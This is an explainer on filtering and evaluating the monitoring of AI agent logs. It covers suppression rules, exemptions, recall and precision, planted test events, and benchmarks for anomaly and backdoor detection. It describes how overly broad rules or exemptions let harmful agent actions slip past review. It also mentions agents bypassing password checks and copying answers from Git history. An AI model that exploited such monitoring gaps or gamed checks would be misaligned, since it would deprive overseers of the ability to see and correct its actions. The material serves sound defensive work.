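The list also has to be specific, or the remainder will fill up with harmless events again. If agents delete 2,000 temporary files a week, a ban on suppressing deletions would make the remainder eleven times as long. Restricting the ban to deletions outside temporary folders would bring back only the deletions worth reading. When an event on the list turns out to be common, as with `--no-verify`, the answer is to fix the cause, which here could mean making the password check faster and blocking the option.

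An action that is harmless once can also be a problem when it is repeated. An agent that downloads the same library 500 times in one trace, for example, is probably stuck. A weekly total might not reveal this, because 500 downloads on top of 4,000 could look like a busy week. A limit for each trace makes the repetition obvious. If agents normally download four libraries per trace, the rule could remove the first 20 downloads and report the rest in a single notice, so that 480 identical lines don't make the other remaining entries harder to find.

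This kind of limit won't catch a bad event that happens only once. The unfamiliar download was one curl command in one trace, so any limit that allows routine downloads would allow it too.

### Exempting a trusted source

Some rules remove events because of who produced them. A company might exempt its release agent because the agent legitimately does many things that would alarm an analyst. The rule saves a lot of reading, but it hides everything the agent does, including anything it does after someone has tampered with its instructions.

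Anthropic discovered in 2026 that it had made an exemption of this sort by accident. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers for blocking requests for help with biological weapons did not block anything on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged conversations were "not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

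The label "internal" covered about 50,000 people who had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people instead of Anthropic, and according to the report, many of those vendors could not have screened out a dangerous applicant.

A company may have good reasons not to block a trusted tester, whose job can include asking for forbidden things, but those reasons don't apply to recording. If anything, the company should keep a fuller record of people and agents for whom it has relaxed other controls. Separate settings for blocking and recording would have let Anthropic stop blocking its testers and still see what the classifier flagged.

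A count of flags could have exposed the mistake much sooner. Some of the contractors were red-teamers, people who deliberately try to get harmful answers from a model. Their work should produce flags all the time, so months without any would have been a clear sign that something was broken. Counting flags applies the filtering loop's inverse check to the monitor's own output.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. According to The Next Web, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

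| Source of the transcript | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same system | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming by others | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 in the last group, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered knowledge that could be used harmlessly or harmfully. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

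That is fairly reassuring, but it depends on one model's reading of the transcripts. If Sonnet 5 failed to flag a dangerous conversation, nobody read it. Anthropic could still examine the contractors' case because the setting had only hidden events from review. It couldn't do the same for the agent that deleted jobs on a computing cluster, because nothing had recorded that agent's activity.

Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. Its February risk report had not treated the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, and the company has since raised its risk estimate for that month from "very low" to "low". A company can guard against such problems by keeping one list of everything its monitoring exempts, including settings inside programs that nobody thinks of as suppression rules. Each entry should list the actions it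 covers as well as the agent or person, so that an exemption for the release agent can apply to publishing a new version but not to reading the payroll database.

### Rules that outlive their reason

The contractors' exemption lasted eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, thezvi objects that such mistakes often last a long time and apply on a very large scale. A wrong suppression rule can stay in place for years because it annoys nobody.

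A rule that was right when the analyst wrote it can become wrong later. The company may stop using an outside service, and the service's web address may then pass to a new owner. An agent may gain an add-on that changes what an old command does. The same problem occurs in the earlier example, where the agent no longer uploads crash reports but the rule for those uploads remains.

Jewitt advises using each filter's comments field to record why the filter exists, with a link to the ticket or investigation behind it. Without this record, the next person cannot tell whether the filter is still needed, and will probably leave it alone for fear of bringing back the noise. Elastic Defend also has built-in filters for known benign system events that stay on unless an administrator turns them off. Its users therefore depend on some rules they did not write and may never have read.

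A comment helps only when someone reads it, so each rule should also have an expiry date. If the 272 rules in the example expire after 13 weeks, about 21 come up for renewal each week. At a minute each, the analyst needs about 21 minutes a week to look at some recent matches and decide whether the original reason for each rule still holds. If she forgets to renew a rule, its events reappear as one pattern, which adds some reading but hides nothing. She can delete rules that have matched nothing since their last renewal, because they save no reading and may hide something later.

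Rules tied to a particular model or version should expire when the company replaces it, even if their expiry date is later. Exemptions for people and agents should expire sooner than rules for listing folders, because more can go wrong while an exemption is in place.

A second reviewer can catch some of what a rule's author missed. The author has just read dozens of harmless examples and tends to see the rule as a description of them. Someone who hasn't read them can ask what else would match and try the rule on a few invented commands. At two minutes per rule, reviewing all 272 would take about nine hours. Reviewing only the rules that involve network access, deletion, stored passwords or a placeholder in place of a host might reduce that to 40 rules and 80 minutes. The reviewer should also see the list of values behind each placeholder. Otherwise both people may approve `curl -O <URL>`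 after reading the same 20 package downloads.

In the filter itself, the order of these checks matters:

```
for each event:
    store it unchanged
    if it is on the never-suppress list:         send it to review
    else if a rule matches the whole event
         and the rule has not expired
         and it allows this task and this agent
         and this trace is within its limit:     hide it and count it
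    else:                                        send it to review
```

The filter stores events first so that any later mistake can be undone. It checks the never-suppress list before the rules so that no rule can override the list. An event goes to review if it lacks a task label that the matching rule requires.

The rule that suppresses every curl command would pass all of these checks. Downloads are too common to go on the never-suppress list, the rule is new, it applies to any task, and one extra download doesn't exceed any limit. The analyst would have to notice how much the rule covers when she writes it, have a second reviewer notice, or find out by testing the filter with planted events. Until then, the unfamiliar download stays in the log, so she can recover it later by narrowing the rule and running it again.

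## How is anomaly detection for agents evaluated?

To find out whether a rule is too broad, an analyst has to check whether bad events still reach review, because she can't tell from the number of events the rule removes. For this check, she needs some bad events whose position in the log she already knows. Researchers who compare detectors also need such events, along with a measure that suits the decision they want to make.

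### What each measure is for

Suppose the only bad event in the example week is the download from the unknown host. The table compares the careful rules, which leave 200 events, with the same rules after the analyst widens one to cover every curl command.

| Measure | Definition | Careful rules | Broad curl rule | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of bad events that reach review | 1/1 = 100% | 0/1 = 0% | Whether to trust a week with no findings |
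| Precision | Share of reviewed or flagged events that are bad | 1/200 = 0.5% | 0/199 = 0% | Whether a flag should block the agent or wake somebody up |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless events that reach review | 199/99,999 = 0.2% | 199/99,999 = 0.2% | How much reviewing time to plan for |

The false-positive rate is the same in both columns because the broad rule removes one more bad event and no more harmless ones. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is even less useful here, since a filter that suppressed the entire log would be 99.999% accurate.

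A suppression rule either removes an event or keeps it. Other detectors score each event, and a team sends events above a chosen threshold to review. The area under the curve (AUC) of recall plotted against the false-positive rate at every threshold is the chance that a random bad event scores higher than a random harmless one. AUC helps a team choose between scoring methods before setting a threshold.

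Even when a detector has a high AUC, a reviewer may have to read many harmless events before reaching a bad one. If the AUC is 0.99 and the week contains one bad event and 99,999 harmless ones, about 1,000 harmless events will score higher than the bad one on average. The problem grows with the size of the log. Grislain, a scientist at the monitoring company Datadog, describes a small model called Mambark that scores 10 billion events a day and passes a shortlist of about 10,000 to an AI agent, so a bad event has to score in the top one in a million to be included. On a public dataset about malicious insiders, Mambark's AUC was 0.879, which means that on average about 12% of harmless items scored higher than a malicious one. Some malicious items may still have scored at the very top, but AUC doesn't measure how many, and Grislain doesn't report the shortlist's recall.

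For ranked lists, the rank of the first confirmed problem is easier to interpret. Zhong and colleagues chose it for Hodoscope because the tool suggests events for a person to read and does not label them as bad. They counted an event only if it was itself misbehaviour, so an innocent step in a cheating trace did not count. Dividing the rank by the number of events gives the fraction of the log that a reviewer has to inspect. This measure helps a team decide how far down a list to read, but it ignores every problem after the first, so a tool could get the best possible score by putting one kind of cheating at rank 1 even if another kind first appears at rank 5,000.

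### Why most reviewed events are harmless

The careful rules keep only 0.2% of harmless events, yet 99.5% of what they leave is harmless. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of all events that are bad:

```
precision = r · b / (r · b + f · (1 − b))

r = recall, f = false-positive rate, b = base rate
```

In the example, r is 1, b is 0.00001 and f is about 0.002, so precision is about 0.5%. To raise it to 50%, the rules would have to filter out all but one of the 99,999 harmless events.

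*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this reasoning to computer security. Its example is a small office network that logs a million records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even if a detector catches all 20 intrusion records, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 adds about 1,000 false alarms, so only 2% of alarms are real. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, there are about ten false alarms, and two thirds of all alarms are real. Lowering recall to 70% at that rate only reduces precision to 58%, so the false-positive rate affects precision much more than recall does.

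Axelsson doubted that any detector of the time could keep its false alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 and still catch most intrusions. He also thought that a security officer would learn to ignore a detector whose alarms were usually false, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. He acknowledged that his figures for the network were assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies to any log in which bad events are rare.

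Half a per cent is acceptable for a suppression filter. The analyst's 200 events form 140 patterns, which she can read in about 23 minutes at ten seconds each, and she expects most of them to be harmless. The same figure would make an alarm useless if it stopped the agent every time an event matched no rule.

Precision changes with the base rate, so a test in which half the traces are bad, as TraceAegis's appears to have been, gives little information about precision in ordinary use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined the evaluations of eleven detectors that read agent traces, including TraceAegis. None of those evaluations varied the ratio of bad traces to harmless ones. Anyone who has a detector's recall and false-positive rate can use the formula above to calculate its precision at a different base rate, but precision or F1 alone is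 not enough.

### Auditing what the rules remove

The analyst can measure precision by reading the events left after filtering. Recall is harder to measure because it also depends on the bad events that the rules removed, which nobody reads. An obvious remedy is to read a random sample of all the removed events.

Suppose she reads 300 of the 99,800 suppressed events and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of the suppressed events were bad, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so she can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the suppressed events, or nearly 1,000, are bad. If the remainder contains one bad event, recall could therefore be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

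Her chance of drawing one particular hidden event is 300 in 99,800, or 0.3%. If the broad curl rule had removed the unfamiliar download, she would almost certainly have missed it in the audit. Even if she spent more than eight hours auditing 3,000 events, at ten seconds each, and found nothing, up to about 100 bad events could still be hidden.

As with Anthropic's sampling, frequent harm is much easier to catch than rare harm. If a rule hides all 1,000 password prints, the audit has a 95% chance of including at least one. The reviewer also has to recognise bad events when she reads them. If she notices only half of them, the upper limit doubles to about 2%.

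If she samples 300 removed events at random, about 274 would come from the 12 rules of round 1, which removed 91,000 events, and only two from the 200 rules of round 3. Reading one event from each of the 272 rules instead would expose a rule whose matches are all harmful, such as one for skipping the password check. It would rarely expose a rule that matches 4,000 benign events and one harmful one. Reading the list of values behind each placeholder is a better way to catch that error than any sample.

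She could also have an LLM judge read everything the rules removed. This costs about $200, which is too expensive for some teams to do every week but reasonable for an occasional test. It would measure recall only against the unusual actions that the judge can recognise.

### Planting bad events

A planted event is a known bad or unusual event that a tester puts into a log to test whether it reaches review. The tester knows how many she planted, so she can calculate recall directly.

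The tester should add the planted events to a copy of the raw log before normalisation, because normalisation can hide an event as easily as a rule can. Each event needs a plausible time, user and trace. The tester keeps a separate list of the events and deletes the copy after the test. If the copy stayed, first-seen detection would record the planted hosts as familiar, and a template miner might widen a template to fit the planted commands.

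Suppose the analyst plants 20 events and 18 reach review. She estimates recall at 90%, but because the sample is small, the exact 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If true recall were 68%, 18 or more events would reach review only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 99%, 18 or fewer would reach review about as rarely. Even if all 20 had reached review, the lower limit would be only 83%. If 90 out of 100 reached review, the interval would narrow to between 82% and 95%.

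This calculation assumes that the planted events are independent. Twenty downloads from twenty invented hosts are close to a single test, since the same rule probably applies to all of them. It is more informative to plant several kinds of event, such as downloads, deletions, permission changes and password reads, and report each kind separately, although each result is then based on very few cases.

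The two misses are more useful than the recall percentage, because each points the analyst to a rule or normalisation step she can correct. All 20 events will then reach review, but this doesn't mean recall has risen to 100%, because she fitted the rules to those events. She needs new events to measure recall again.

Planting can also test the rules one at a time. For each rule, the analyst can keep a made-up command that differs from a harmless one in one important detail, like those she used to test drafts. Whenever somebody edits the rules, a program can check in seconds that all 272 made-up commands still reach review.

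### Do planted events resemble real ones?

The interval from 68% to 99% describes recall for events like the planted ones. An analyst who writes both the rules and the test will probably plant only events she had in mind while writing the rules, so it is better for a colleague who hasn't seen the rules to choose the events.

Planted events can be too easy to catch, which inflates the recall estimate. For example, a command that downloads a program from evil.example and runs it matches no reasonable suppression rule, so it always reaches review. The altered commands are good for finding gaps, but they are deliberately difficult, so the share that reaches review is not an estimate of recall for ordinary attacks. Replaying commands from real incidents comes closest to measuring that recall, but few public incidents have full logs, and the rule writers may already have read about them.

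Constructed events can also differ from real ones in ways unrelated to harm, such as length. AgentDrift, a benchmark of agent traces, addresses this by testing a simple classifier that sees only surface features. According to *What Standard Evaluations Hide*, the classifier is only meant to check that these features are not enough to solve the benchmark. An analyst could run a similar check by asking a colleague to pick out the planted events using only length, timing and formatting. If the colleague succeeds, an LLM judge that finds the events might be relying on the same features.

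AI developers test their own monitoring with planted material. OpenAI and Anthropic use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions that a misaligned model might take, and check whether their monitors flag them. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from a research organisation that works on AI policy, argues that the published results do not allow outsiders to judge how well the monitoring works. It recommends that companies report four figures:

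- the fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the fraction of synthetic attacks that the monitoring pipeline sends to human review
- the fraction of those that the reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

Its fifth recommendation is to make synthetic attacks resemble those a real model might attempt, because the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

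These figures are most useful together. Suppose a company monitors 25% of its agents' outputs, its pipeline sends 90% of synthetic attacks to review, and reviewers escalate 80% of those. If real attacks resemble the synthetic ones and are spread evenly across all outputs, the company would act on about 18% of them, far fewer than the 90% figure alone would suggest.

GovAI says that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of the flagged transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. Under the definition of recall used here, an attack counts as caught only if it reaches a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but its recall could still be low. If there were 100 bad transcripts, and employees noticed the ten most obvious, a monitor that caught only those ten would have a recall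 of 10%.

The delay between a bad event and its detection matters because two systems with the same recall can differ in how much damage they prevent. If bad events are equally likely at any time, an analyst who reads the unfiltered actions once a week learns of one three and a half days later on average. That is soon enough to correct a faulty configuration file but too late to stop a theft.

### Events, traces and labels

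The same detector can look good or bad depending on whether the test counts events or traces. In the example week, the rules leave 0.2% of events for review but flag about 18% of traces, because a trace is flagged if any of its events remains after filtering.

The same choice affects the base rate in published datasets. *Try with Simpler* (2023) counts a group of log lines as anomalous if at least one line in it is, so larger groups are more likely to be anomalous. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022) grouped the log of the Thunderbird supercomputer by hour and, separately, into blocks of 100 lines. In the test data, 20% of the hourly groups were anomalous, compared with only 0.1% of the 100-line blocks.

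Scoring by event shows a reviewer where to look, but requires a label for each event. Scoring by trace suits harm that comes from a combination of events, none of which deserves the label alone, such as the three ordinary steps that together leak customer records. But it can credit a detector for luck, as when the detector flags a trace containing a theft because of an unusual but harmless spelling check. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, six of the nine studies on detecting anomalies in agent runs assess the whole run, and three identify a part of it.

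Evaluating a detector also requires deciding what counts as bad, and Wang and colleagues point out that the same run can satisfy one set of criteria and violate another. For example, two groups of researchers disagreed about whether running the plain `git log` command was cheating. Wang and colleagues recommend assessing the quality of the labels separately from the detector, and letting a test accept more than one answer when the record doesn't show who or what was responsible. Snowflake's reviewers did something similar when they left 26 sessions unresolved.

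Labelers should not know which events the filter removed, because they may assume those events are harmless. Ideally, two people label each event independently, and the evaluators report how often the two disagree. If they disagree on 10% of events, a two-point difference between detectors is weak evidence that one is better.

### Later weeks, other tasks and other models

Rules and detectors should be tested on data from after the period they were built on. Many researchers instead shuffle a log before dividing it into training and test data, which mixes later events into the training data. If an analyst wrote rules from a random half of two months of agent events, the rules would already cover a testing tool that the company adopted in the second month, and they would leave very few events to review in the other half. In real use, the new tool's events would have filled the set left for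 review for a week.

*Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang, 2026) measured the effect of shuffling across 672 combinations of dataset, detector and preparation, using seven collections of software logs. Shuffling inflated the results of detectors trained on labelled examples, but not of those that learn without labels. Suppression rules probably belong with the detectors trained on labelled examples, since an analyst who approves a rule labels its pattern as harmless.

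The base rate can also change over time. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* found that 48.5% of the blocks in the earlier part of the log from Spirit, another supercomputer, were anomalous, compared with 3.5% in the later part. A threshold that gave good precision on the earlier part could give many more false alarms per real problem on the later part.

Another question is whether a detector works on agents that run on a language model it has not seen. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) tested detectors for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours deliberately built into an agent, on 1,198 traces from six language models. Detectors trained on one model's traces were right 92.7% of the time on that model but only 49.2% of the time on the others, which is no better than chance if half the traces came from backdoored agents.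 The paper attributes the drop to features such as timing, which vary a lot between models. Telling the detector which model produced each trace raised accuracy to 90.6% across all six, but that presumably required training examples from each model, so it would not help when a new model is first used.

*OpenClawBench* (2026) trained a detector on traces from five models and tested it on 455 traces from a sixth. Its F1 score was 0.767, compared with 0.793 for a detector trained on all six. Only about 73 of the 455 traces were anomalous, so this small gap could be due to chance. GPT-5.4, without training on the task, scored 0.483 on the same traces.

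Training on several models instead of one may explain part of the difference between the two results, though the tests also differed in what they were meant to detect. *OpenClawBench* ran each experiment once, on controlled tool calls, and had fewer than 35 test examples for each of the three rarest types of anomaly. It warns that the results do not establish accuracy in a company with its own tools and longer tasks.

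Most evaluations do not thoroughly test whether a detector still works when conditions change. Of the eleven that *What Standard Evaluations Hide* examined, three did not test any change over time or between tasks, and the other eight tested this only in a limited way, for example by keeping the test tasks separate from the training tasks. Six did not report a test on a second benchmark or on traces from the system the detector was meant to protect, and the other five did this only in part. An analyst can run a simple version of these tests by writing filter rules from one team's agent logs and applying them to another team's, then recording how much is left after filtering and what share of planted events is still there.

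### What the server-log benchmarks measure

Most research on log anomalies uses a few old collections of server logs. One, HDFS, comes from a system that stores large files in blocks across many computers. It contains about 12.6 million lines in 575,061 sequences, and 2.9% of the sequences are anomalous. Another, BGL, comes from a supercomputer and contains about 4.7 million lines, 7.3% of which are anomalous.

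*A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2024) examined six log data sets. Many recent detectors use deep learning to find events in an unusual order, but the review found that most anomalies in these data sets had little to do with order and that simple methods could detect them.

The code that accompanies the review, *anomaly detection log datasets*, includes several of these simple methods. Each learns from about 1% of the normal data. On BGL, a detector that flags any type of event it has not seen before reached an F1 score of 0.993, with a recall of 99.95%, and took less than a second to run. This is first-seen detection in its most basic form. On HDFS the same idea did much worse, while a detector that compares how often each type of event occurs in a sequence, ignoring the order, did well. The last column uses the formula for precision to show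 what would happen if only one sequence in 100,000 were bad:

| Detector on HDFS | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | Precision at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New types of event | 36% | 0.02% | 98% | 0.53 | 2% |
| Unfamiliar sequence length | 37% | 0.01% | 99% | 0.54 | 4% |
| Counts of each type of event | 99% | 0.25% | 92% | 0.96 | 0.4% |
| Unfamiliar runs of ten events | 100% | 100% | 3% | 0.06 | 0.001% |

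The last detector has perfect recall because it flagged every sequence. The third detector has by far the best F1 score on the benchmark, but at the lower base rate it would produce about 250 false alarms for every real problem.

Current models score close to the maximum on some of these collections. Grislain reports F1 scores of 1.000 for Mambark on Thunderbird and 0.999 on BGL. But checking events against a list of familiar ones scores 0.993 on BGL, so these results are weak evidence that Mambark's 97 million parameters help. On HDFS, Mambark scores 0.941, slightly below the counting method, although the two tests may have prepared the data differently. Evaluations of new detectors should therefore include a simple list of familiar events for comparison. The tests of HyGLAD did not include one.

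The labels also make scores harder to interpret. In HDFS, 316 anomalous sequences have the same event counts as sequences labelled normal. A detector that uses only the counts must either miss these anomalies or flag the matching normal sequences too. According to the code's documentation, two public versions of BGL label some lines differently, so two papers that report results on BGL may have used different labels.

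Results on one collection of logs do not transfer reliably to another. Nyyssölä and colleagues found that results varied so much across their seven collections that they did not recommend any single method for all of them. Reducing log lines to templates improved detection on some collections and worsened it on others. Training on data without anomalies tended to help, but someone has to identify that data first.

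These benchmarks also have little in common with an agent's log. HDFS has only 33 event types, and its software produces them in much the same way every time. In BGL, a new event type nearly always indicates trouble, whereas in a coding agent's log it is usually a harmless command phrased in a new way. A method that scores 0.99 on BGL could therefore leave an analyst many of these harmless commands to review.

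### What the agent datasets lack

Wang and colleagues list 18 public datasets of agent traces, nearly all from 2025 or 2026. Judging by their descriptions, nine are mainly for finding out where or why an agent went wrong. Seven more record agents at work without focusing on errors, including SWE-chat, a set of real sessions between developers and coding agents. One rates the quality of each step. Only TraceSafe-Bench is described as covering security risks, and it also covers ordinary errors in tool calls.

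Failed runs are a poor substitute for harmful ones because an agent can fail without doing damage, as when it gives up on a bug, or appear to succeed by copying the answer from the Git history. Several of the datasets consist only of failed runs, so they cannot be used to measure how often a detector flags normal runs.

The survey describes the datasets as differing in format, level of labelling detail and collection method. Some traces come from real runs, while researchers generated or altered others to contain errors. These differences make it hard to train a detector on one dataset and test it on another. None of the dataset descriptions mentions the record a suppression filter needs, which is several months of ordinary work by the same agents, with a few harmful events in known places and at least one change of model.

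Until such a dataset exists, an analyst has to build her own test. She could write rules from the first two months of her company's log, plant events in the third, and measure recall on the planted events and the false-positive rate on everything else. Researchers without a company log could use real sessions like those in SWE-chat.

Nobody knows whether the unplanted events in the log are all harmless. If the filter leaves one of them, the test will count it as a false positive, although it might be a real problem that no one had noticed. Somebody should read the unplanted events that the filter leaves before calculating the false positive rate. The filter may also remove real problems that nobody planted, which would make recall look better than it is.
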